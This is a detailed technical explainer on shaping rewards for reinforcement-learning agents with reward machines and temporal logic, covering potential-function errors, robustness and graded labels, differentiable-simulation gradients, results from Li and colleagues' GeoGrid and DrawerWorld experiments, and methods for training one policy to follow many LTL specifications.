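$$v(u) \leftarrow \max_{\langle u, u', \varphi, r \rangle} \left[ r_{u,u}\,\frac{1-\gamma_{RM}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma_{RM}\big(r + v(u')\big) \right].$$

Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that receives a reward of −1 for every step it spends in lava. Leaving the lava earns no reward, so the potential would be 0 everywhere without the correction. With the correction and a discount factor of 0.97, the potential is about −4.7 five steps from the edge of the lava and −1 one step from it, so it rises as the agent approaches the edge. When several self-loops have different rewards, the formula assumes that the agent always collects the largest.

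### The three-triangle task in numbers

Suppose the agent has just started the three-triangle task. The nearest red object is a circle 5 steps away, and the nearest triangle is a green one 8 steps away. The first edge requires $R \wedge \triangle$, pays nothing and leads to $u_1$, so

$$\Phi = \min(0.97^5,\, 0.97^8) \times 0.97 \times v(u_1) \approx \min(0.859,\, 0.784) \times 0.97 \times 0.544 \approx 0.413 .$$

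But neither object is a red triangle. If the nearest red triangle is 12 steps away, the condition's true value is $0.97^{12} \approx 0.694$, and the potential should be 0.366. The minimum overestimates it by 13%.

The direction of the error matters more than its size. At this point the potential rises as the agent walks towards the green triangle, which is useless for the first subgoal. The worst case is an empty cell with a red circle on one side and a green triangle on the other. The potential there is 0.512, as high as in a cell right next to a red triangle. To reach the red triangle, the agent has to leave this local maximum and move through cells with lower potential.

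### Where the estimate goes wrong

The minimum can only overestimate an "and", because making both parts true takes at least as long as making either one true alone. It also doesn't account for incompatible conditions. No GeoGrid cell is both red and green, but $R \wedge G$ still gets a high value between a red object and a green one.

A similar error affects the colour task that forbids triangles. Its first edge requires $R \wedge \neg\triangle$. Since nearly every move ends on a cell without a triangle, $V_{\Diamond\neg\triangle}$ is almost always close to 1, and the minimum is just $V_{\Diamond R}$. The potential is therefore as high next to a red triangle as next to a red circle. Touching the triangle ends the episode with a reward of −1, and the agent has to learn to avoid it from that penalty.

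An "or" has the opposite problem, because the maximum can underestimate its value but never overestimate it. Reaching "red or blue" never takes longer than reaching red alone or blue alone. Suppose an action leads to a red object half the time and to a blue one otherwise, with no second chance. Each colour alone has a value near one half, so the maximum is also near one half, although the agent is certain to reach one of them. In a deterministic world that the agent fully observes, the maximum is exact, because the agent can head for the nearer alternative.

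The formula also assumes that the agent triggers no other edge on the way. In the task of visiting all six objects in order of colour, the shortest route to a red triangle may cross a blue circle, and crossing it ends the episode. The potential doesn't reflect this risk, because the maximum keeps only the value of the best edge.

Using $v(u')$ for the next machine state adds another error, because this value does not account for how far away the next subgoal is. Just before the agent reaches the red triangle, the potential is 0.512. If the green triangle is 14 steps away, the potential drops to 0.467 when the agent reaches the red one, so the agent loses shaping reward for completing a subgoal. This happens whenever the green triangle is more than 11 steps away.

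None of these errors changes the best policy, as long as the agent uses the exact shaping formula. At worst, a poor potential slows learning.

### The missing discount

But Li and colleagues left out the $\gamma$ in front of the new potential and added $\lambda(\Phi(x_t) - \Phi(x_{t-1}))$. They set the weight $\lambda$ to 1, except in the task of holding the red box, where it was 0.1. They report that leaving out $\gamma$ worked much better than the standard version in every case, and acknowledge that it gives up some theoretical guarantees.

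They do not explain why it worked better, but the example above suggests a reason. When the agent is 8 steps from the nearest triangle, its next move earns:

| Move | Standard shaping | Without the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the triangle | 0 | 0.013 |
| Staying put | −0.012 | 0 |
| Away from the triangle | −0.024 | −0.012 |

The standard formula never gives a positive reward here. A good move gets zero reward because the gain in potential exactly offsets the discount. In DrawerWorld, the standard formula would have penalized even perfect progress. The primitive value functions there use a discount factor of 0.9975, so a perfect step raises the potential by 0.25%, but the policy trains with a discount factor of 0.99, which takes off 1%. The agent would lose about 0.75% of the potential on each perfect step, and the penalty would grow as the gripper approached the box. These losses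 cancel out over a whole episode, but an agent that has never finished the task has not experienced that yet.

Without the discount, the terms no longer cancel. They add up to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(x_T) - \gamma\Phi(x_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t\Phi(x_t).$$

The last sum is a bonus for every step in a promising state. An agent that reaches a high-potential state short of the goal and stays there keeps what it gained on the way. Waiting forever at a potential of 0.5 is worth almost 0.5, half the reward for finishing the task immediately. The 1999 theorem no longer applies, so the best policy for the shaped reward may not be the best one for the task. The simplified formula is exact for undiscounted returns, where $\gamma = 1$, and Li and colleagues score their agents without discounting. Their shaped agents also learned to complete tasks instead of waiting short of the goal. The risk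 that an agent will wait is greater when the final reward is distant or unlikely.

### Robustness scores

Several earlier methods also used a measure of progress for each proposition, but Li and colleagues note that a person usually wrote it by hand. In signal temporal logic, the specification provides this measure, because the robustness score of a single inequality is the margin by which it holds or fails. "And" takes the minimum of the scores it combines and "or" takes the maximum, as in the fuzzy rules above. "Eventually" takes the maximum over time and "always" takes the minimum.

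A robustness score has a value at every step, but it doesn't always tell the agent that it is making progress. In experiments by Bozkurt and colleagues, a quantity $x$ starts near 0 and must first exceed 3 and later fall below −3:

$$\Diamond\big(x > 3 \wedge \Diamond(x < -3)\big).$$

At $x = 0$ both inequalities fail by 3, so the score is −3. If the agent moves to $x = 3.5$, it satisfies the first inequality, but the second fails by 6.5. The score is the best value over the whole history, so it stays at −3. It begins to rise only once the agent has come back past 0, so it doesn't improve during the first half of the task.

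They trained agents on robustness rewards in five simulated environments and compared them with agents that used their reward machine with clocks. The robustness agents saw up to 500 past values of $x$ or had a recurrent network. When the task required only the ordering and a safety limit, the reward machine agents did better in four environments, and the robustness agents were competitive in the fifth. When the task also required a return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit, the robustness agents did much worse, while the reward machine agents stayed optimal or nearly so. Grading the machine's transitions by distance hardly changed how often its agents succeeded, but they usually succeeded by a wider margin.

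Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use signal temporal logic to trigger the edges of a reward machine. In one test, an agent must pick up a key and then open a door. On a 12 × 12 grid, their agent scored 0.979 on average and took 27 steps, while an agent trained only on the environment's own reward scored 0.197 and took 926 steps. Each method had five runs, so one success and four failures would give a score of 0.197. However, the second agent had no reward machine, so the experiment doesn't show that signal temporal logic made the difference. A plain reward machine might have done as well, because "has the key" is an ordinary true-or-false proposition.

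A cart-pole experiment by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues shows a danger of rewarding partial progress. The cart must visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there, while keeping its pole upright. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. In some training runs, it learned to stay at A, for a total reward of about 800. The researchers then added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps in a row, and all ten runs reached about 3,000. However, this fix required someone to notice the bad behaviour and write a formula for it. A potential-based bonus for reaching A would not have rewarded the agent for staying there.

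### Graded labels

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces true and false with a degree of truth between 0 and 1. For a cart balancing a pole, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is vertical and falls to 0 as the angle reaches 0.209 radians. The paper's quantitative reward monitor is an automaton with registers that store the running minimums and maximums. At each step, it outputs the degree to which the trace so far satisfies the formula. If the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor gives a fixed penalty, or no reward, for the rest of the episode.

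They compared these monitors with true-or-false ones in 12 environments, using a separate measure of task completion averaged over training. The quantitative monitors did better in 11. The gain was largest in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum. It scored 94.8% with the quantitative monitor and 4.8% with the true-or-false one. In most of the gridworlds the difference was small, and in Frozen Lake the true-or-false monitor scored higher, 62.2% to 59.0%. The paper points out that a simple distance measure ignores obstacles and can lead the agent into a dead end. The environments' own hand-written rewards still did better in most cases, and the quantitative monitors clearly beat them only in Mountain Car and Sokoban.

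The method requires someone to write a graded label for each proposition, which takes more work than a yes-or-no test. It also uses the degree of satisfaction directly as the reward instead of as a potential, and this can change which policy is best. For "eventually reach the goal", the monitor stores the highest degree so far, so an agent that has once come 90% of the way receives 0.9 at every later step, even if it never arrives.

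### Gradients through a simulator

A different approach tells the agent how each action would change the reward. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, write each proposition as $g(s) > 0$ and treat it as true with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-g(s)}} .$$

These soft labels turn the automaton state into a list of probabilities, as in neural reward machines, and the reward depends on the total probability of the accepting states. If the simulator is smooth too, the return is a smooth function of the agent's actions, so the learner can compute how a small change in an action would affect it.

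In their parking example, a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at a constant rate and must stop in a parking area before reaching the grass 20 metres ahead. Only rates between 2.5 and 5 m/s² succeed. With true-or-false labels, the return is nearly flat outside this range and jumps at its edges, so a small change in the rate usually has no visible effect. Soft labels smooth out the jumps. The slope is still slight in most places, but a derivative computed through the simulator is much less noisy than one estimated from trial runs.

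The experiments used a cart-pole and three simulated legged robots. On the cart-pole and the one-legged robot, the gradient-based learners reached returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps, on a scale where 1 means certain success. PPO, a standard algorithm, needed the full 100 million steps on the one-legged robot. SAC, another standard algorithm, learned nothing useful on the cart-pole in any of its five runs. Overall, the gradient-based learners achieved up to twice the returns of the standard ones.

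Soft labels seem to help only the gradient-based learners. Those learners did much worse with true-or-false labels, in most cases worse than PPO and SAC. PPO and SAC did no better with soft labels than with true-or-false ones.

The paper also bounds how far soft labels can shift the return. With four propositions, each correct with probability 0.9, and a discount factor of 0.99 in accepting states, the bound is about 0.01. This looks too small. The proof counts only the cases where all four labels are wrong at once, with probability $0.1^4$, but a single wrong label can move the automaton. At least one label is wrong with probability $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$, and putting that into the same formula gives 0.97, which is too large to be useful for returns between 0 and 1. Soft labels are safe when the states lie far from the boundaries of the propositions, but less safe near them.

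### Choosing a signal

| Signal | What it needs | Helps before any label changes | Effect on the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential from the machine state alone | A labelling function | No | None |
| Primitive value functions | Labelled recordings | Yes | None with the exact formula, possible without the discount |
| Robustness as reward | An inequality for each proposition | Often, but not in every sequence | Can change it |
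| Quantitative monitor | A hand-written degree of truth for each proposition | Yes | Can change it |
| Soft labels with gradients | An inequality for each proposition and a differentiable simulator | Yes | Small if the labels are nearly certain |

In DrawerWorld, a person could write "the distance from the gripper to the red box" and skip the primitive value functions. But if the box is in a closed drawer, the robot has to move its gripper away from the box to reach the drawer handle. The distance would not count this as progress, while a value function learned from recordings of people opening drawers can. With only a camera, the agent has to learn to measure progress from recordings or get that measure from a pretrained vision-language model. A learned labelling network is differentiable, so it could supply soft labels from images, but the gradient method would still need a differentiable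 model of how the robot and the box move.

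## Training the policy and what the experiments found

Li and colleagues tested the complete method on seven tasks, four in GeoGrid and three in DrawerWorld. In GeoGrid, the agent chooses one of four moves at each step. DrawerWorld adapts Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. Its robot observes 78 numbers for the positions of the gripper and the objects, and at each step it sets four numbers that control the gripper.

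| Task | What the agent must do | Average recording | Best recording | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Reach a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order | 0.04 | 1 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Loop | Repeat that sequence as often as possible | 0.04 | 3 | 5.36 ± 0.08 |
| Logic | Reach all six objects, red before blue and blue before green | 0.00 | 1 | 0.94 ± 0.01 |
| Safety | Reach a red, a blue and a green object in order, never touching a triangle | −0.84 | 1 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
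| Hold-Red-Box | Lift the red box and hold it as long as possible | 41.7 | 736 | 1538 ± 130 |
| Pickup-Each-Box | Pick up the red, blue and green boxes in order | 0 | 0 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Show-Green-Box | Lift the green box, after revealing it if it is in a closed drawer | 0.22 | 1 | 0.61 ± 0.06 |

All scores are undiscounted returns under the true labels, and the number after ± is the standard error over five runs. The highest possible score is 1 except in Loop and Hold-Red-Box, where the maximum is unknown.

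On three tasks, the agent's average beat the best recording. The clearest case is Pickup-Each-Box, which no recording completes. In Hold-Red-Box, the agent's average return was more than twice that of the best recording. On Logic and Show-Green-Box, the best of hundreds or thousands of recordings beat the agent's average, but the average recording did much worse than the agent. The 0.22 for Show-Green-Box is not a human success rate, since the operator was often not attempting the task.

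### Training settings and costs

The agent learns with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, but limits how much the policy changes in one update. The limit here is about 20%. Once a good action's probability has risen by that much, raising it further in that update doesn't increase the objective that PPO maximizes.

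Sixteen copies of the environment run in parallel, and PPO updates the policy after every 16,000 steps in GeoGrid or 64,000 in DrawerWorld. The agent trained for 2.5 million steps on Sequence, 4 million on Loop, 10 million on Safety, 20 million on Show-Green-Box and 15 million on each of the other three tasks. In DrawerWorld, 15 million steps is only about 234 rounds of updates.

Each run used one GPU and 16 CPUs, and took up to 6 hours in GeoGrid and 16 hours in DrawerWorld. If the time is proportional to the number of steps, five runs of all seven tasks took about 260 GPU-hours. The total is this low only because the robot is simulated. A physical robot that takes ten actions per second would need 17 days of nonstop practice for 15 million steps, and someone would have to put the boxes back after every episode.

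Li and colleagues used mostly the same settings for all tasks in an environment, but they adjusted two for particular robot tasks. They reduced the weight of the shaping reward in Hold-Red-Box and PPO's bonus for varied behaviour in Pickup-Each-Box. They don't say how they chose these values. If they chose them by comparing actual returns, those returns influenced training even though the agent never saw them. Someone without true labels would have to choose by perceived return or by watching the robot.

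After training, Li and colleagues scored each policy on 100 episodes in GeoGrid or 20 in DrawerWorld. The perfect score on Pickup-Each-Box means 100 successes in 100 episodes over the five runs, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. In the final paper, they say they ran the whole training pipeline five times, but in an earlier version they mention only five independent reinforcement learning runs. If they reused one labelling network in all five, the standard errors don't include the variation from training that network.

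### Learning whole tasks instead of symbols

Li and colleagues' central claim is that an agent can learn a few symbols from a small dataset and combine them into tasks it has never seen. To test this, they compared their method with three others that use the same recordings but learn about whole tasks. They also trained their own agent without shaping, and with shaping based only on the machine state.

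| Task | Cloning from a formula | Cloning per task | Learned reward model | No shaping | Shaping by machine state | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loop | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 | 4.68 | 5.27 | 5.36 |
| Logic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Safety | −0.84 | −0.85 | −0.14 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Hold-Red-Box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1538 |
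| Pickup-Each-Box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Show-Green-Box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy recorded actions. Here the policy also receives an LTL formula, so a person can later request a new task by supplying a new formula. The recordings came without formulas, so Li and colleagues wrote a program that generates formulas from five common templates, such as visiting places in order or always avoiding something. They gave each recording one randomly chosen formula that it satisfied. An event counted as patrolling only if it occurred at least five times in a GeoGrid recording, or at least 200 times in a DrawerWorld recording.

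In GeoGrid, this policy did no better than the recordings, with the same scores of 0.04 on Sequence and −0.84 on Safety. That isn't surprising, because the recorded agent moved at random and there was almost no skill to copy. Two of the test formulas were also wrong. The Safety formula requires the agent to visit three triangles and also never to touch one, so no behaviour satisfies it. The Logic formula allows blue objects after only one red object, while the task requires both red ones first. The Safety and Logic scores are therefore weak evidence about the method, though correct formulas would probably not have made it succeed, given its Sequence score.

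For per-task cloning, Li and colleagues gave the learner the list of tasks in advance. For each task, the policy copied only the recordings with a positive return. The few GeoGrid recordings that complete Sequence are random walks that did so by chance, and the policy that copied them succeeded 5% of the time.

The result on Show-Green-Box is more informative, because a human operator succeeds in about 77 of the 350 DrawerWorld recordings. The cloned policy still scored 0. The paper does not analyse why. Cloned policies often fail because small errors take them into states that no recording covers, where they have not learned to recover. More recent imitation methods might do better with the same 77 recordings.

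The third baseline, a learned reward model, is the closest to the full method because it also trains a policy with PPO on rewards that the agent computes itself. One network reads the whole history and predicts the reward for each test task directly, without detecting propositions. It also predicts when the task ends and how much reward is still to come, and the agent uses this last estimate for shaping. The network learned from the correct rewards for every recording.

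In GeoGrid, the network almost always predicted a reward near zero, probably because rewards are so rare in the recordings. In Sequence, only 0.04% of the recorded steps earn one. Safety was the exception, because most of its random recordings touch a triangle, so the network had thousands of penalties but few successes to learn from. The agent's score of −0.14 suggests that it learned to stay away from triangles but not to finish the task. In DrawerWorld, the network gave high rewards to behaviour that earned almost no reward under the true labels.

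### What shaping contributed

Li and colleagues describe the gains from shaping in GeoGrid as modest, which is true of Sequence and Loop but not of Logic and Safety, where the agent scored 0.00 and 0.23 without shaping. On Logic, the only reward comes after the sixth object, and a visit in the wrong order ends the episode. Only 8 of the 720 possible orders are allowed, so an agent that picked objects at random would have a 1 in 90 chance of getting the order right, and it would also have to find all six before time ran out.

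Shaping by machine state removes most of this difficulty, because the agent receives a bonus for each correct visit. Two of the six objects are red, so even a random agent has about a one-in-three chance of earning a bonus at its first object. With this shaping alone, the score on Logic rose to 0.94.

The primitive value functions, which measure progress towards the next subgoal, then added almost nothing in GeoGrid. They raised the score by 0.03 on Safety and 0.09 on Loop, and made no difference to the other two. An agent moving randomly in GeoGrid reaches objects often enough that it doesn't need a signal that it is getting closer.

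In DrawerWorld, where propositional sparsity makes the bonus for machine states useless, success depended on those value functions. They come from recordings of a human operator, so they serve as a kind of demonstration. The agent therefore began Pickup-Each-Box with information about how to approach a box, though it had not been shown the whole task. Li and colleagues did not test whether a hand-written measure of distance to the box would have worked as well.

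### How far the results reach

The comparison with the learned reward model is strong evidence that composition helps when data is scarce. Both methods used the same recordings, learning algorithm and number of steps, and the baseline had the advantage of access to the test tasks beforehand. The full method's policy does receive the machine state, while the baseline's policy has to learn from experience what to remember. But this difference can't be the main reason the baseline failed in GeoGrid, because its predicted rewards there were almost all zero and no policy could have learned much from them.

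Li and colleagues used one dataset per environment and did not vary its size, so the experiments don't show how the comparison would change with more data. The 350 recordings may be far more than the method needs or close to the minimum. With a hundred times as many, including some in which the operator handles several boxes, the reward model might work well.

They also wrote all three baselines themselves and trained them from scratch. None is a large pretrained robot model, which might be able to pick up three boxes from an English instruction with little or no extra training. The paper argues that such models often fail on complex or unfamiliar tasks, but it does not test one. The experiments also ran only in simulation, with labels generated by code instead of people. The results therefore show that learning the symbols works much better than learning the tasks when given a few hundred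 cleanly labelled recordings in a simulator, but not that formal specifications beat learning from data in general.

### Why Show-Green-Box reached only 0.61

Show-Green-Box had the longest training and many successful recordings, yet the agent failed in about 39% of episodes. The paper does not explain this.

A standard error of 0.06 over five runs means the individual runs' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.13. Scoring each policy on only 20 episodes would produce a standard deviation of about 0.11 even if every run had the same success rate. So the runs probably all ended up at a similar level, instead of some learning the task and others failing completely. That suggests a shared cause for the failures, such as a kind of starting position that every policy handles badly.

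The closed drawer probably causes most of the failures. When the box is on the table, the robot only has to lift it, but when the box is in a closed drawer, the robot has to pull the drawer open, let go of the handle, reach inside and grip the box without hitting the sides. If the agent always succeeded with the box in the open and never with it in a closed drawer, a score of 0.61 would mean that 61% of the test episodes began with the box in the open. Reporting the score separately for each starting position would show whether the drawer is the cause.

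Labelling errors are another possible cause. The formula that the cloning baseline received for this task has separate cases for a box in one drawer, in the other, or in neither. If the reward machine branches in the same way, one wrong label at the first step could put it on the wrong branch for the rest of the episode. Training one agent on the true labels would help distinguish the two explanations. If that agent also scored about 0.61, the learned labels would not be the cause. Li and colleagues did not report such a run for any task.

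### A rerun in 2026

*RM-VLM* reran the full method and the version with shaping by machine state on all four GeoGrid tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each. It used these runs as a baseline for labels from a vision-language model, which did equally well.

The rerun was easier than the original in some ways. Objects appeared in one of 10 fixed layouts instead of in random cells, so a policy could memorise the layouts. The dataset had 46,890 steps, about a tenth as many as the original, but far more successes. The program that recorded it followed one of the four test tasks in each episode and headed straight for the next subgoal 70% of the time. But the agent had to work from rendered images instead of arrays that give each cell's colour and shape.

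In a separate test that trained policies only from recordings, *RM-VLM* also found that rewards for machine states sped up learning. Adding a measure of progress towards the next subgoal gave no further benefit on Logic and Safety. *RM-VLM* attributes this to the rule that computes "and" as a minimum, which overestimates progress. The result agrees with the small gains in the original GeoGrid experiments. Nobody seems to have rerun DrawerWorld yet, although it produced the strongest results.

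### When the learning curve stays flat

An agent that computes its own rewards can fail in a confusing way. A perceived return of zero may mean that it never completed the task, or that it did and its labels missed it. It helps to log these quantities throughout training:

- the perceived return without shaping, and the total shaping reward separately;
- how often each proposition becomes true;
- how often the machine follows each edge, and the machine state in which each episode ends;
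- the highest potential that the agent reaches in each episode.

Before training the policy, one can run the learned labelling function and the reward machine over the recordings and compare the resulting return with the return under the recorded labels. For Show-Green-Box, about 22% of the recordings should succeed. If only 5% succeed under the learned labels, a detector is missing events. For Pickup-Each-Box, no recording should succeed, but the machine should still leave its first state whenever the operator lifts the red box. Passing this check is a minimum requirement, because the network was trained on these same recordings.

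In a robot environment from *RM-VLM*, the learned labels were right 87% of the time overall, but the detector for "the window is fully open" found only 38% of the true cases, so a task that depends on the window being fully open could look impossible to learn.

| What the logs show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A proposition is almost never true, even on recordings that contain the event | A detector that never fires | Measure its recall, lower its cut-off or add examples |
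| The labels work on the recordings, but the machine never leaves its first state in training | Propositional sparsity | Plot the potential along a successful recording |
| Every episode ends in the same later machine state | A dead edge, or a subgoal that is too hard | List the sets of propositions that satisfy the edge and can really occur |
| The shaping reward rises, but the perceived return stays at zero | The agent waits in a promising spot | Restore the discount in the shaping formula or reduce its weight |
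| The return settles at 0 in a task with a penalty | The agent avoids everything | Count how often episodes end in success, in failure or at the time limit |

For propositional sparsity, the number of episodes without an event gives a rough estimate of how rare that event is. If the robot has not lifted the box once in 3,000 episodes, its chance of doing so is probably below one in 1,000 per episode, and training longer is unlikely to help. The potential should rise along a recording as the gripper approaches the box. If it doesn't, the value functions need better data; otherwise, the agent may need a larger weight on the shaping reward or a larger bonus for varied behaviour.

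A dead edge, whose condition can never be true, can look just like a difficult subgoal, since the agent gets stuck at the same point either way. A developer can tell them apart by setting the machine to the stuck state by hand and replaying a recording that achieves the next subgoal. In Pickup-Each-Box, this means starting the machine in the state after the red box is lifted and replaying a recording of the operator lifting the blue one. If the machine doesn't change state, the edge or the detector is at fault. If it does, the policy may not have learned to lift the blue box yet. The detector could also be failing in situations missing from the recordings, such as when the red box is no longer where it started, so the next step is to watch a few of the agent's own episodes with the labels shown beside the video.

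## Training one policy to follow many specifications

Li and colleagues trained a new policy for every specification. Their four GeoGrid tasks took 31.5 million steps in total, and a fifth would have needed millions more. The alternative is to train one policy that takes both the specification and the state of the environment as input. A person can then write a formula the agent has never seen, and the agent acts on it immediately.

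Training a general policy can take about as much training as a policy for one hard task. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) used 15 million steps per environment, after which a new formula required no further training. But training needs thousands of different formulas and a way to score the agent on all of them. A general policy is also less reliable on any particular task. It may fail on an unusual formula, which the user discovers only by running it, whereas a developer can keep training a single-task policy until it works. Separate training makes sense for a robot that will repeat one job for years, but up to 16 hours of training per instruction, as in DrawerWorld, is impractical for a household robot that gets new instructions every hour.

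The policies that Li and colleagues trained can't switch tasks, because the machine state they receive is only an index. State $u_1$ may mean "has visited a red triangle" in one task and "has failed" in another. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) points out that a general policy must process any automaton, and that tasks requiring similar behaviour should look similar to the policy.

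### Random formulas and progression

*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) draws a random formula at the start of each training episode. The agent receives 1 for satisfying it, −1 for making it impossible to satisfy, and 0 otherwise. One family of tasks combines several ordered sequences, such as "C, A, B in that order, and D, A in that order". It contains more than $5 \times 10^{39}$ tasks, so the agent can practise only a tiny fraction of them and has to learn what the operators mean.

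To keep track of what remains to be done, the method rewrites the formula after every step. This is called progression. A proposition becomes "true" or "false" according to the current labels $\omega$, and "until" follows the rule

$$prog(\omega,\, \varphi \,\mathsf{U}\, \psi) = prog(\omega, \psi) \vee \big(prog(\omega, \varphi) \wedge (\varphi \,\mathsf{U}\, \psi)\big).$$

In other words, either $\psi$ is satisfied from this step on, or $\varphi$ holds now and the whole requirement carries over to the next step. Suppose the agent must reach an egg and then a door without touching lava:

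| Agent's cell | Remaining formula | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | $\neg lava \,\mathsf{U}\, (egg \wedge (\neg lava \,\mathsf{U}\, door))$ | 0 |
| Door | $\neg lava \,\mathsf{U}\, (egg \wedge (\neg lava \,\mathsf{U}\, door))$ | 0 |
| Egg | $\neg lava \,\mathsf{U}\, door$ | 0 |
| Door | true | 1 |

The first visit to the door leaves the formula unchanged because the agent doesn't have the egg yet. When the agent reaches the egg, the rule produces "$\neg lava \,\mathsf{U}\, door$, or the original formula". Anything that satisfies the original also satisfies the shorter formula, so a program can drop the original. If the agent steps on lava before finishing, the formula becomes false and the reward is −1.

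The remaining formula serves the same purpose as the machine state. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that a policy given only the environment state and the remaining formula can do as well as one given the whole history. Unlike an index, the formula also means the same thing in every task. An agent that has just reached the egg has the same formula left as one whose task was only to reach the door, so practice on either task helps with the other. Progression does not help with endless tasks. "Visit green again and again, forever" always progresses to itself, so the agent never receives a reward.

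### Turning the formula into network input

The policy network needs the formula as a list of numbers. Vaezipoor and colleagues compared recurrent networks, which process the formula one symbol at a time, with a graph neural network, which combines each operator with its operands, moving up the formula's syntax tree. They tested both on a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each appearing in two cells.

Both kinds of network did well on formulas like those in training, but the graph network did much better on longer ones. When the researchers doubled the maximum depth of avoidance formulas from three to six, the graph network scored 0.98 out of 1, while a recurrent network with progression scored 0.42. A recurrent network without progression scored −0.03, so rewriting the formula matters as well as encoding it properly.

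They also pretrained the formula encoder in a toy world where each action makes one proposition true, so that it could learn what "until" means without also learning to steer a robot. This sped up training in the target environments.

An easier approach is to tell the policy only which proposition to achieve next. Such a policy is called myopic because it ignores later steps. In one example, two rooms each contain a blue square. One room also contains a red square and the other a green one, and the doors lock once the agent enters. If the task is "blue, then green", the agent has to choose the room with the green square before it reaches a blue one. The myopic policy succeeded half the time.

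### Planning over the automaton

Jackermeier and Abate handle most of the logic outside the network. A program translates the formula into a Büchi automaton and finds the paths that lead to a cycle through an accepting state. It turns each path into a list of steps, each with a set of labels to reach and a set to avoid. The policy trains only on random lists of this kind, starting with short ones.

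Given a new formula, the agent uses the policy's value function to estimate how well it would do on each path, then follows the best one. For "reach green or yellow, but never blue", it can choose yellow if a blue zone lies close to the green one. It chooses again whenever the automaton changes state. The method also works for endless tasks. On five complex formulas in the letter grid, it succeeded 97–100% of the time, compared with 41–79% for *LTL2Action*.

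Listing sets of labels becomes unwieldy when many propositions can be true together. With four propositions, the condition "$a$ and not $c$" covers four sets. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, give the network short logical conditions instead. They tested this method and *DeepLTL* in a simulated warehouse where an agent carries crates and vases between regions. Training conditions joined at most two propositions, but six test tasks required three at once. The new method succeeded on 77–97% of attempts, depending on the task, and *DeepLTL* on 4–78%.

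The same paper shows that planning ahead still matters. In one environment, all green zones disappear when the agent first enters a purple one. On three tasks where the agent must account for this, the new method succeeded at least 92% of the time. The myopic method from *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) succeeded 49–65% of the time, though its successes often took fewer steps.

### Combining reusable skills

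Another option is to learn a small set of skills and combine them by calculation. In *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022), the agent learns a value function for each proposition and combines them with the same rules that Li and colleagues use for shaping (minimum for "and", maximum for "or"). When used for shaping, the minimum can wrongly favour a cell between a red circle and a green triangle.

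Skill machines avoid this error because each value function also depends on the set of propositions that will be true when the agent stops. For "red and triangle", stopping at the red circle has a high value for "red" but a low one for "triangle", so the minimum is low. Only stopping at a red triangle has a high value for both. However, the agent must learn values for every set of propositions that could be true when it stops, and the number of these sets can double with each new proposition.

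To handle constraints, the agent also records whether certain propositions have changed along the way, so it can distinguish reaching the button after crossing the blue region from reaching it without crossing that region. For a new task, a program finds the most valuable edge out of each machine state and combines the skills needed to follow it while avoiding the edges that lead to failure.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the resulting policy completes the task if the agent can achieve the condition on every edge from every environment state. The rooms with locking doors violate this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the policy may take a longer route than necessary, because it optimises each subgoal separately.

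In an office gridworld, the agent learned 11 skills in 100,000 steps and then performed four delivery and patrol tasks almost optimally without further training. Ordinary Q-learning did not learn the hardest of these tasks in 400,000 steps. When the agent continued with Q-learning from the combined skills, it did better than every other method in the comparison. *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) deals with the inefficient routes differently, by giving each skill the list of later subgoals as an extra input.

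*LTL2Action*, both methods from Jackermeier and co-workers, *Skill Machines* and the method with future-dependent skills all assume access to the true labelling function. This function lets a program compute the reward for any formula, so generating millions of training tasks takes almost no effort. Without correct labels, the agent can neither score its training episodes nor determine which part of a formula it has completed.

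### Learning the symbols and the policy together

Pannacci and colleagues remove this assumption. Their agent uses the graph network and progression from *LTL2Action*, but it progresses the formula using a learned grounder's most likely prediction. The grounder learns from the rewards through a neural reward machine for each training formula. The formula encoder trains for 10 million steps in the toy world and then stays fixed, which worked better than updating it while the grounder was still making many mistakes.

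One test environment is a 7 × 7 grid with five kinds of item, each in two cells. The agent sees the grid as a 56 × 56 colour image. The other environment is FlatWorld, with its coloured zones. Pannacci and colleagues compared their agent with one that had the true labelling function and with a 2020 method by Kuo, Katz and Barbu. They know of no other earlier method that handles unseen formulas without true labels. The 2020 method builds a separate network for each formula from recurrent modules, one for each proposition and operator.

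The agents trained on two kinds of formula. "Ordered" tasks combine sequences that the agent may interleave, and "avoidance" tasks also forbid one item throughout. The tests then used formulas with longer sequences or with more sequences at once:

| Environment and task | Test formulas | Learned grounder | True labels | Kuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, ordered | As in training: up to 4 sequences of up to 5 items | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
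| | Sequences of 15 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| | 12 sequences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.842 |
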